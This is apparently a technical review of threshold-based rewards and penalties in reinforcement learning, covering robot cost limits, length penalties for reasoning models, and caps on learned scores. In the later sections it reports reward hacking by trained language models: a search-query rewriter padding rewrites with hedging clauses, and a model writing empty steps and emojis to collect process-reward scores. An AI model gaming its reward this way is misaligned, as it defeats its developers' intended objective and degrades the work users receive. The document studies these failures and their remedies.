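The results also give some reason to doubt that unused budget is waste. On PointCircle1, CPO reached a reward of 32.7 at a cost of 12.9, while CRPO reached almost exactly the same reward at a cost of 109.1. The comparison is imprecise because CRPO's rewards varied widely from run to run, but the extra danger brought no visible gain in reward.

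Ma and colleagues nevertheless judge a result better the closer its cost is to the limit of 25, whether above or below. By that standard, ACPO's 26.9 on CarGoal1 beats PPO-Lagrangian's 21.0, although only PPO-Lagrangian is within the limit. This is reasonable if 25 is an arbitrary setting for comparing algorithms. But if someone had set it as the most danger a real robot could safely cause, only PPO-Lagrangian's result would be acceptable.

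In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had a limit of 2 on each of several costs, and every method stayed within the limits. The reward per episode, divided by the maximum episode length of 1,000, was 0.93 for ACPO and 0.81 for PPO-Lagrangian. ACPO's cost for abrupt changes of action was 1.44, while PPO-Lagrangian's was only 0.29. This fits the idea that using more of the allowed cost can increase reward, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

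### Average costs and the worst episodes

The mixture used in the proof meets an average limit of 25 even though about 12% of its episodes have a cost of 100. If a cost of 100 means a wrecked robot, the designer has probably chosen the wrong limit. An average limit doesn't restrict how the cost is distributed across episodes, so a policy can offset a disastrous episode with several uneventful ones.

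*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that has two options. Going left earns a reward of 1 and causes 1 unit of damage, and the robot can do it repeatedly. Going right ends the episode. If damage may average at most 5 units per episode, the best policy based only on the current state goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It causes 5 units of damage on average, but none in 17% of episodes and more than 10 in 13%. If the limit must instead hold in every episode, the best policy goes left five times and then right. This policy earns the same average reward, 5, but always causes exactly 5 units of damage.

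This second policy has to keep track of past damage. A robot that cannot remember it can be certain of complying only by never going left, and then it earns no reward. Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the information the policy receives. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method, Sauté RL, which also adjusts the reward according to the remaining budget.

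Certainty cost nothing in that example because the damage was predictable. When it is not, the robot has to plan for the worst thing that could happen. Castellano and colleagues define k(s, a) as the smallest budget that makes action a safe in state s:

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if damage could occur on the way there and 0 otherwise. Because the formula does not include probabilities, a robot with no remaining budget must avoid a corridor with a one-in-a-million risk of damage, however long the detour, just as it would if damage were certain.

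This kind of guarantee also requires knowing which events are possible. Castellano and colleagues give a bound on the number of simulator trials needed to learn this. For 100 states, 10 actions and 99% confidence, the bound is about 1,700 trials of each action in each state if every possible event has at least a 1% chance. If some events have only a one-in-a-million chance, the bound rises to about 17 million. The guarantee is therefore most practical where dangerous events are common in testing or known in advance.

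A less strict option is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, say the worst tenth, a measure called conditional value at risk. The mixture from the proof far exceeds a limit of 25, since its worst tenth averages 100. The more a robot's costs vary between episodes, the more reward it loses under this limit. Suppose the invented robot's episode costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The worst tenth then average about 8.8 above the mean, so keeping them at 25 requires a mean of about 16.2, which lowers the robot's reward from 43.75 to about 30.

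Training can lower average cost without reliably lowering the cost of bad episodes. *SHAPO* (2026) used simulated walking robots to test a training method designed for safer exploration. Both the standard algorithms and the new method reduced average cost, but only the new method consistently reduced the cost of the bad episodes. On PointGoal1, Sauté RL had the lowest cost rate of the existing methods, and adding the new method to it lowered the rate further without reducing reward.

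Other researchers set limits for individual situations, as some language-model developers do for individual prompts. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single λ, which applies the same weight everywhere, with a network that gives each state its own λ. The weight can then be high near an obstacle and low in open space. The paper reports high rewards within the limits on Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

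The simplest response is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. In the example, training to 20 instead of 25 lowers the reward from 43.75 to 36. The multiplier gives a good estimate of this drop in advance. At λ = 1.5, each unit of tightening lowers the reward by about 1.5, so five units lower it by about 7.5. A stricter limit is a sensible correction for methods like IPO, which finished two or three units over the limit in three of the four navigation tasks. It does less about rare disasters, because a policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of 17 and 15 in the rest averages 20 and still complies.

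Strict limits can also hinder learning. Xu and colleagues argue that a robot held to its final limit from the start may settle on a long detour and never discover the direct route it could later have made safe. They start with a loose limit and tighten it gradually, and report higher rewards at the same final limit. Ma and colleagues found less benefit from a schedule set in advance. On the four-legged robot, IPO earned more reward while the limit was loose, but lost most of that advantage as the limit tightened and finished at 0.86, compared with 0.85 under a fixed limit. The benefit of starting with a loose limit seems to depend on how it is tightened.

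### A threshold that made training easier

In these examples a threshold leaves the robot free to cause harm up to the limit. When the penalised behaviour is harmless in small amounts and necessary for the task, the same freedom is useful. Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-rotor drone to pick up objects with a hook, carry them and release them. Abrupt commands strain the hardware, so the researchers penalised changes in the drone's four commands from one step to the next, but only beyond a threshold:

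penalty = w · ‖max(0, |a_t − a_(t−1)| − 0.12)‖

Here a_t is the set of commands at step t, and changes of up to 0.12 in each command incur no penalty. The penalties for speed and tilt have the same form.

One experiment tested the threshold's contribution by training a simulated drone only to hook an object, using penalty weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2.0. With the threshold, the drone learned the task at all three weights. Without it, the drone succeeded only at 0.02, though training became unstable towards the end. At the two larger weights, it moved very smoothly but did not learn to hook the object.

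The reward formulas suggest why. The drone earns at most 0.6 per step for closeness to the handle, and about 0.18 if it hovers a metre away, so reaching the handle adds at most 0.42 per step. At a weight of 2.0 without a threshold, a combined change of 0.21 in the commands incurs a penalty of 0.42. Hovering with almost no change in the commands then earns more reward than making the corrections needed to approach the handle. With the threshold, many of those corrections incur no penalty, whatever the weight.

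This matches the earlier calculation for the hinge, in which any weight above a certain level gives the same optimum. Jin and colleagues also found stronger evidence that the threshold controls the drone's behaviour: lowering it made the commands smoother, with only minor effects on the task reward. The experiment supports the claim that a threshold makes a badly chosen weight much less damaging. However, they did not try weights below 0.02, so a penalty without a threshold might work well at some smaller weight.

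In real flight, the drone still averaged 0.803 metres per second, almost exactly the 0.8 at which the penalty began. Without the penalty, it averaged 1.097 and spent about 75% of the flight above 0.9. With the penalty, it spent about 30% above 0.9, so 0.8 was a typical speed rather than a maximum. Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid higher speeds partly because their simulator leaves out aerodynamic effects that become important at those speeds. If the simulator had been unreliable above 0.8, the drone would have spent much of its flight in that range, and the penalty would have needed to start at a lower speed.

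## Length limits for models that reason in text

The drone's designers penalised only excessive abrupt movement because the task required some. Reasoning length poses a similar problem. Reasoning in text makes language models more accurate, but every token costs money and keeps the user waiting, and much of the text is unnecessary. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, that repeatedly rechecks its answer to 1 + 1. The same model averaged 10,177 tokens per answer across four mathematics benchmarks.

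Long reasoning can also make answers worse. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) used a probe to estimate how confident a larger, 7-billion-parameter version of this model was throughout its reasoning. The model's confidence typically levelled off after about 1,650 tokens, but it went on to write about 3,700. On their development problems, the later reasoning overturned a correct answer 21.0% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 5.1% of the time. Stopping at the best moment would have raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.3%, but that moment can only be identified in hindsight.

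### The main forms of length reward

Let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L the length in tokens and T the limit. Truncation, which Hou and colleagues used in *ThinkPrune*, gives

R = C if L ≤ T, and 0 otherwise

The ramp in *DAPO* softens this cutoff by adding the following term to the score for correctness:

−min(1, max(0, (L − 16,384) / 4,096))

An answer of 17,408 tokens therefore loses 0.25. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a plain hinge penalty, −λ · max(0, L − T), with λ = 0.0001, so an answer 1,000 tokens over the limit T loses 0.1.

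Other developers add a bonus, w, for staying within the limit. Let S be 1 if L ≤ T and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA's Liu, Dong and colleagues, who proposed GDPO, tested R = C + w·S, which gives the bonus whether or not the answer is correct. The LASER reward of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, R = C + w·C·S, gives it only for correct answers.

In L1, a method by Aggarwal and Welleck, each prompt states a target length. One version, LCPO-Max, treats the target as a maximum:

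R = C · clip(α(T − L) + δ, 0, 1)

Here clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. The other version, LCPO-Exact, is two-sided and penalises any distance from the target:

R = C − α · |L − T|

The table compares these forms for a limit of 4,000 tokens, using invented settings. The ramp covers the 1,000 tokens after the limit, each bonus is 0.5, α is 0.0005 and δ is 0.5.

| Reward | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Correct, 3,900 | Correct, 4,200 | Correct, 8,000 | Wrong, 1,000 |
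|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge, λ = 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bonus for any short answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bonus for short correct answers | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LCPO-Max | 1 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| LCPO-Exact | −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 | −1 | −1.5 |

LCPO-Max is one-sided, but its effective threshold is lower than the stated limit. With these settings, the reward keeps rising until the answer is down to 3,000 tokens, which is 1,000 below the limit. LCPO-Exact uses a two-sided reward that encourages a model to pad easy answers, since a correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores worse than one of 4,200. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) also uses a two-sided reward, which peaks at a budget that shrinks during training.

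### Where trained models stop

Most of the trained models stay well below their token limit rather than just under it. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with truncation at 8,192 tokens, its answers averaged 1,795 tokens (22% of the limit) on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 4,465 (55%) on AIME 2024, a much harder competition. With LCPO-Max and a maximum of 4,096 tokens, the averages ranged from 875 to 1,718.

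Tighter limits brought the averages closer to the threshold. With LCPO-Max and a maximum of 1,024 tokens, answers averaged 933 tokens on one benchmark, 938 on another, and 1,303 on AIME, which exceeded the limit. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), raising the token budget by 20%, from 5,120 to 6,144, lengthened answers by only 0.3% on MATH-500 and 5% on a set of Olympiad problems.

Average lengths could hide a cluster of the hardest answers just below the limit. But a threshold should also produce an average well under the limit when length is hard to control. Suppose the lengths of a model's answers follow a log-normal distribution, with about two-thirds of them between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median. Keeping 99% of the answers under 4,000 tokens then requires a median of about 1,250. This safety margin, like the one in the test-coverage example, is needed because length is hard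 to control, and it is large because reasoning length varies so much.

The average also gives little information about which answers became shorter. Jayabahu and Adeleke trained the 7B model with the same length penalty for every problem. On problems from the AMC, another mathematics competition, its mean reasoning length fell by 5.9%, from 6,280 tokens to 5,911, but the median rose by 7.7%, from 4,100 tokens to 4,414. The clearest reduction came in the 6.6% of answers where the model had become confident and then reasoned its way to a wrong answer. The text after the point of confidence in those answers fell from 6,369 tokens to 2,289. Jayabahu and Adeleke think the cause is that one score for thousands of tokens carries very little information about where to stop.

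Figures from *StartLux-Decision* suggest a similar pattern. Its models choose between given options and can reason for up to 4,096 tokens when unsure. After training with a penalty that began at 3,072 tokens, the 9B model's mean reasoning length on held-out questions fell from 2,494 tokens to 868. The share of its reasoning that hit the 4,096-token limit without finishing also fell, from 54.1% to 6.1%. Excluding those cases, the mean was about 606 tokens before training and 658 after, so the entire reduction came from reasoning that had previously hit the limit. The second mean may be slightly higher because it includes some of the cases that used to hit the limit and now finish.

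Zhuang and colleagues tried several budgets for the 4B model. Its finished reasoning averaged about 790 tokens before this training, 700 with a budget of 3,072 and 500 with a budget of 512. The loose budget mainly removed the runaway cases, while the tight one also shortened ordinary reasoning. The overall mean with the 512-token budget was 511. This match is probably a coincidence rather than threshold-hugging, because the same model averaged roughly twice the budget on a harder set of questions.

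Other experiments changed typical answers much more than Jayabahu and Adeleke's did. Liu, Dong and colleagues used the same 7B model with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and the share of AMC answers over the limit fell from 57.2% to 0.3%. More than half the answers had been over the limit, so the change cannot have affected only the longest ones. A variant of LASER reduced the same model's mean length on AMC problems from 6,433 tokens to 2,694. All three studies also drew training problems from the DeepScaleR collection, so the small effect in *The Halt Vector* seems to come from its particular penalties or training runs.

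The effect of a length limit seems to depend largely on how many answers exceed it before training. If only a few do, most of the reduction in length comes from those few, but if most do, typical answers have to become shorter.

A length limit can also shorten answers that were already within it. Only about 15% of the 1.5B model's MATH500 answers originally exceeded 8,192 tokens, yet training with truncation at that length reduced the mean across all answers from 5,042 tokens to 1,795. Even if the overlong answers had averaged 20,000 tokens, the rest would have averaged about 2,400, which is above the mean after training, so they must have become shorter too. The same policy writes all the answers, so a habit learned on hard problems can carry over to easy ones.

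### The cost on hard problems

Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared several rewards on the 1.5B model. The relative reward in the table has no threshold and gives a correct answer a higher score if it is shorter than other answers to the same question. LASER-D is a version of LASER whose length limit depends on difficulty. The last column shows average accuracy over four benchmarks.

| Training | Mean tokens, all four | Mean tokens, AIME | MATH500 accuracy | AIME accuracy | Average accuracy |
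|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,177 | 15,956 | 83.9% | 28.9% | 56.9% |
| Truncation at 8,192 | 2,915 | 4,465 | 81.8% | 24.8% | 55.3% |
| Truncation at 6,144 | 2,009 | 2,821 | 80.9% | 20.2% | 52.3% |
| Truncation at 4,096 | 1,646 | 2,481 | 77.7% | 19.2% | 49.4% |
| Relative reward | 3,085 | 5,628 | 78.1% | 28.1% | 54.7% |
| LASER, limit 2,048 | 2,895 | 4,815 | 83.6% | 29.2% | 57.1% |
| LASER-D, minimum limit 2,048 | 3,059 | 5,158 | 82.2% | 31.0% | 58.2% |

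Truncation at 8,192 tokens cut token use by 71% and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points. Lowering the limit to 4,096 saved another 1,269 tokens per answer but lowered accuracy by a further 5.9 points. Accuracy fell most on AIME. More than 75% of AIME answers had originally exceeded 8,192 tokens, so with truncation most of them would have been marked wrong even when the reasoning was sound. The 4.1-point loss on AIME 2024 amounts to little more than one of its 30 questions, but accuracy fell further at each tighter limit. The 7B model lost only 1.2 points on AIME with truncation at 8,192.

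The relative reward, by contrast, barely changed AIME accuracy but lowered MATH500 accuracy by 5.8 points. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that it encouraged overly brief answers to simple questions. Truncating responses at 8,192 tokens, a threshold-based penalty, led to about the same overall token use but lowered MATH500 accuracy by only 2.1 points.

A developer can easily miss the damage a length limit does to performance on hard problems. In *StartLux-Decision*, the 512-token budget cut the 4B model's mean length on held-out questions by 55% while accuracy rose slightly, from 74.35% to 74.58%, so on those figures this budget looks like the best choice. Zhuang and colleagues also tested the model on DecisionPivot, a set of decisions that often require calculation. Most of the questions come in pairs, with one detail changed between the two so that the answer changes, and a pair counts as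 correct only if the model gets both right. The next table gives its accuracy on pairs.

| Training of the 4B model | Mean tokens, held-out questions | Accuracy, held-out questions | Accuracy, DecisionPivot pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,140 | 74.35% | 60.4% |
| Budget 512 | 511 | 74.58% | 52.9% |
| Budget 2,048 | 677 | 74.28% | 59.2% |
| Budget 3,072 | 722 | 74.82% | 59.9% |
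| No length penalty | 1,186 | 74.48% | 61.7% |

The model lost accuracy mainly on long calculations. With the 2,048-token budget, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on DecisionPivot questions where the model had previously used fewer than 512 tokens, but fell by 5.9 points where it had used between 2,048 and 4,095. Raising the budget to 3,072 reduced this loss to 4.2 points. Removing the penalty gave the highest accuracy on pairs, but about a third of the reasoning traces on DecisionPivot then reached the generation limit before finishing.

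Under the same kind of penalty, the 9B model's accuracy on DecisionPivot pairs rose from 53.3% to 59.9% with a budget of 3,072, and to 61.1% with a budget of 2,048. Before training, the model had failed to finish its reasoning on 54% of the questions, often because it was repeating itself. Accuracy on those questions rose by 7.3 points with the looser budget. But accuracy on long calculations that it had finished before training fell by 3.4 points with the looser budget and 5.8 with the tighter one. A length limit can therefore help a model that gets stuck in loops and still hurt it on problems that need long reasoning.

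In a separate test on an earlier version, Zhuang and colleagues replaced the part of the reward that measured decision quality with random noise. Nearly all of the model's reasoning still finished within the generation limit. The length penalty was therefore enough to stop the runaway reasoning whether or not the model was learning to decide well, so a high completion rate is poor evidence that reasoning has improved.

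### An easy reward that displaces a hard one

Staying under a limit is much easier to learn than solving a hard problem. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained three models on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for any answer of at most 4,000 tokens. They compared GRPO with their own GDPO, which normalises the two rewards separately. With both methods, the 1.5B model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered with GDPO, but it recovered less with GRPO and began to decline again after about 400 steps.

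The harm appeared mainly on AIME. The 1.5B model's accuracy there fell from 29.8% to 23.1% with GRPO, but only to 29.4% with GDPO. A third model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fell from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and to 56.9% with GDPO. Accuracy rose on several easier benchmarks, probably because the models were also being trained on mathematics.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tried giving length a lower weight with the 7B model. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

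The shape of the reward suggests why. Let p be the chance of a correct answer when the model stays within the limit, and q the chance when it reasons for longer. With a bonus of w for any short answer, staying within the limit earns p + w on average, and going over earns q. Longer reasoning pays only if

q > p + w

When the length reward has weight w = 0.5, exceeding the limit raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, and few problems allow so large a gain. At w = 0.25, the gain must exceed only 25 points, which more problems allow. GRPO further reduces the effect of the weight, because in groups where every answer is wrong it amplifies even a small length reward, as it did the brevity bonus.

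A gate changes this comparison. In its general form, it replaces a reward r_k with

r_k if r_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

where r_l is the reward that has priority and t is its threshold. Here r_k is the length bonus and r_l is correctness, so a short wrong answer earns nothing. Staying within the limit now earns p(1 + w), and longer reasoning pays if

q > (1 + w) · p

Suppose a hard problem has p = 5% and q = 20%. With w = 0.5 and no gate, short reasoning earns 0.55 and long reasoning earns 0.20. With the gate, short reasoning earns only 0.075, so long reasoning earns more. On an easy problem with p = 90% and q = 95%, short reasoning still earns more with the gate, 1.35 against 0.95. The gate therefore weakens the incentive to stay within the limit on problems where extra reasoning helps most, even though the limit is the same for every problem.

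The next table gives results for the 7B model with w = 1. Each cell gives the accuracy, with the share of answers over 4,000 tokens in brackets.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, no gate | GRPO, gate | GDPO, no gate | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6% (26.0%) | 94.1% (0.5%) | 93.2% (2.7%) | 93.9% (0.1%) | 93.9% (1.4%) |
| AIME | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
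| AMC | 82.9% (57.2%) | 83.8% (0.6%) | 82.9% (8.6%) | 84.0% (0.3%) | 85.9% (3.8%) |
| Minerva | 49.8% (41.8%) | 53.2% (0.2%) | 53.2% (2.5%) | 53.8% (0.1%) | 53.4% (1.0%) |
| Olympiad | 58.2% (60.6%) | 60.2% (1.1%) | 59.1% (10.3%) | 59.7% (0.4%) | 60.8% (6.2%) |

With the gate, more answers exceeded the limit on every benchmark, and by far the most on AIME, as the calculation predicts. With GDPO, accuracy rose on three benchmarks, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on one, but with GRPO it rose only on AIME and fell on three of the others. GDPO's gain of 4.6 points on AIME again amounts to between one and two questions, so the shift in length is firmer evidence than the gain in accuracy. The gate also made the weight work as a control, since lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of answers over the limit.

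LASER's bonus has the same gate, which helps explain its results in the earlier table. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model's answers averaged 1,913 tokens on MATH500 and 4,815 on the harder AIME problems, without the loss in accuracy that truncation caused.

In their coding experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded the 7B model for the share of tests its programs passed, and added a bonus for staying within 4,000 tokens if the program passed every test. With GDPO, the average share of tests passed on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, rose from 47.3% to 65.8%, while the share of answers over the limit fell from 83.0% to 14.3%. All the versions they compared required a program to pass every test to earn the bonus, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of that requirement.

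They then added another easy, ungated reward, this time for programs that ran without errors, whether or not their output was correct. With GDPO, the share of CodeContests programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed also fell on all four coding benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. With GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three of the four. These results only weakly support the idea that any easy ungated reward crowds out a harder one.

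### Limits that vary with difficulty

A gate adjusts to difficulty indirectly, but a developer can also set a different limit for each kind of problem. LASER-D sorts problems into easy, medium and hard according to how many of the model's own attempts succeed. Every 20 steps or so, it sets each group's limit to the shortest length at which the model can expect at least one complete, correct answer:

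(share of answers that fit within the limit) × (minimum number of correct answers) ≥ 1

With eight attempts per problem, the minimum number of correct answers is six for easy problems, three for medium ones and one for hard ones. The limit therefore has to fit only a sixth of the answers for easy problems and a third for medium ones, but all of them for hard ones. In effect, hard problems have almost no limit below the 16,384-token maximum for training.

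For the 1.5B model, LASER-D's gain over LASER, which uses a fixed limit, is modest. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report an average accuracy of 60.3% for LASER-D and 58.7% for LASER, at settings that gave similar lengths of about 3,500 to 3,600 tokens. For the 7B model, LASER-D was more accurate (75.4% compared with 73.6%) and produced shorter responses (3,315 tokens compared with 4,158). Most of the benefit for the small model seems to come from replacing truncation with a gated bonus.

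With a related version of LASER, backtracking fell from over 30% of classified reasoning steps to just above 10%, while the shares for checking results and listing cases stayed about the same. This suggests that much of the reduction in length came from cutting abandoned attempts, though a language model classified the steps.

Jayabahu and Adeleke had less success with limits for individual problems, although their calculations before training looked promising. With one limit for all problems, all eight attempts at a problem received the same score about 52% of the time, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. When each problem had its own limit, based on the lengths of its correct answers, this happened only about 1% of the time. But after training, the best version with individual limits reduced mean length by 4.5%, less than the 5.9% from the simple penalty. A reward that distinguishes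 well between answers during training may still not teach the model when to stop.

They eventually stopped using a length reward. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that made it stop reasoning sooner, then trained the model to shift its activity in that direction once it had reasoned long enough to answer correctly. Training on only 24 problems reduced reasoning by 20 to 24% on five sets of unseen problems, while accuracy fell by at most 2 points. The model also tended to cut more reasoning on problems where more of it was unnecessary, with a correlation of 0.70 across 100 problems. The saving was smaller than LASER-D's, and they tested the method on one model.

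*StartLux-Decision* has the model first give probabilities for the options without reasoning, then reason only if the highest probability is below 90%. On one general benchmark, the 9B model reasoned on about 29% of the questions and used no reasoning tokens on the rest. The method works only if the model is usually right when it is confident.

None of these methods ensures that a model will reason at greater length when a user allows it. Liu, Dong and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens when they tested their models, but the 7B model trained with GDPO and no gate exceeded 4,000 tokens in only 0.2% of its AIME answers, and it scored lower than before training. It had learned to be brief even when it was allowed more tokens. Alternating between training phases with and without a limit might help, since long reasoning would still earn its full reward some of the time, but the unlimited phases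 might also bring back some of the unnecessary text.

### A cap that the reward left out

In mathematics, cutting off an answer usually removes the result, so truncation is a severe penalty. In other tasks, the first part of an output can be useful by itself, so a cap may carry no penalty. For example, in *CoRe*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model for TikTok's video search to rewrite a user's query in light of the last video the user had watched. The reward was higher if a relevance model matched the rewrite more closely to videos that people clicked than to videos they ignored.

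The system cut off every rewrite at 30 tokens, and the relevance model scored the remaining text with no penalty for being unfinished. During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer each week and an increasing share hit the cap, while the reward kept improving. Wen and colleagues found that the model had learned to add clauses covering several things the user might have meant. The relevance model slightly favoured text that shared more words with the clicked videos, so this hedging could raise the score.

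They fixed the problem by multiplying the reward by two factors:

min(25 / L, 1)^0.05 · 0.98^cut

Here L is the length in tokens, and cut is 1 if the rewrite hit the cap and 0 otherwise. The first factor is a one-sided threshold at 25 tokens. Both factors are mild, and a rewrite that hits the cap still keeps about 97% of its reward.

To test the fix, they trained two models on the same week of data, one with the penalty and one without. The penalty reduced the share of rewrites that reached the cap from 82% to 38%, and the mean length from 27.56 tokens to 22.89. Rewrites that ended before reaching the cap averaged about 16 tokens without the penalty and 19 with it, so the mean fell only because fewer rewrites reached the cap. The score for relevance to clicked videos also rose, from 0.374 to 0.394. This is evidence against the idea that hedging had been raising that score, though the test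 compared only two models.

The reward measures alone had shown no sign of trouble during the pilot. The system now blocks a weekly update if the average length, the share of rewrites hitting the cap or either of two other measures falls outside a set range, even when the reward has improved. Over five months, it blocked three of 20 updates for this reason. Wen and colleagues report that a check on the reward alone would have let all three through.

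## Learned scores with the top cut off

The relevance model in TikTok's search system was a learned scorer, and learned scorers are often least reliable at the top of their range. Designers can therefore stop rewarding scores above a threshold. Here the threshold is a remedy for metric gaming, but it has its own side effect when a scorer rates each step of a model's reasoning.

### Why the highest scores mislead

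Choosing an output for its high score also favours outputs that the scorer has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

The winner's curse alone does not justify a cap. Suppose a score is the sum of an output's quality and a random error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An output that scores 1 then has an expected quality of 0.5, and one that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Higher scores overstate quality by more, but the higher-scoring output is still better on average, so a cap would only discard information.

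A cap helps when the highest scores come mostly from errors. Suppose instead that ordinary outputs get accurate scores, again with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but one output in 1,000 contains a trick that earns an enormous score even though its quality is 0. A system uses best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. The table gives the average quality of the returned output, with ties at the cap broken at random.

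| Outputs generated (n) | No cap | Scores capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 2.27 |

With 1,000 outputs, the trick appears at least once 63% of the time, and without a cap it wins whenever it appears. The cap gives it the same score as every ordinary output that scores above 2, and those are about 23 times as common. With 100 outputs, the cap does slight harm because it removes the difference between a score of 2.1 and a score of 3.

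Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as selection gets stronger in best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Training can show the same rise and fall. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one reward model for training and the other as a test. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the first no longer meant higher scores from the second. One reason to expect this, according to Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, is that as the policy changes, its text becomes less and less like the text the reward model learned from.

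Wang and colleagues tested caps with ARGS, a method that uses a reward model's scores to adjust a language model's choice of each token, without training. They increased the influence of the scores in four stages and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the unadjusted model. Without a cap, the scores rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good fell below 40%. Caps of 5 and 2 per token lowered the scores and raised GPT-4's ratings when the influence was strong. With the cap of 2, GPT-4's ratings did not decline.

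### A reward for every reasoning step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1, so a policy gets feedback before it reaches the answer. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added such scores to an ordinary reward for correct answers. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small, older model, and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems.

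The model learned to write steps that did nothing to solve the problem. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each one still added to the total reward, which reached 146.42. Since no step can score above 1, the solution must have had at least 147 steps.

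A correct answer earned a reward of 5 in this training, so six extra steps at 0.9 each, or 39 at 0.13 each, earned more than solving the problem. The scorer's training data may explain why empty steps scored so well. Gao and colleagues labelled a step correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. An attempt can usually still reach the answer after an empty step in a sound solution, so this rule would label the empty step correct.

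Their first remedy, Clip, replaces each step's score with

min(score − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. This is the hinge penalty from earlier, with a weight of 1 and a threshold of η, applied to every step. With η = 0.9, say, all the steps that scored 0.93 or more earn nothing, and a step that scored 0.13 loses 0.77. A hundred such steps would have gained 13 under the raw scores and would lose 77 under Clip.

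The subtraction matters as much as the cap. With only the cap, min(score, η), each additional step could still receive a reward of up to 0.9, so the total could grow without limit.

The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the reward for correctness already covers it. If a solution's five steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, the rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0. They add up to 0.98, the score of the first step. The rewards from any later step onward, except the last, also add up to that step's score, however many steps follow.

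The table gives accuracy on MATH. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With one learned score for the whole answer | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| With raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
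| With normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| With normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The models were trained for five epochs (passes through the training data) unless the table gives another number. Training on raw step scores cut greedy accuracy to less than half its starting value within one epoch. Normalising the scores only delayed the damage. Clip removed nearly all of the damage, but it did not beat the plain reward for correct answers under greedy decoding. The combination beat that reward by 0.86 percentage points, or about 43 of the 5,000 test problems.

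Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Averaged over all six models, Clip and Delta together beat the plain reward by 0.4 points with greedy decoding, though one model got worse, and by 1.2 points with sampling. The two remedies reliably made the step scores safe to use, but the scores then improved results only slightly.

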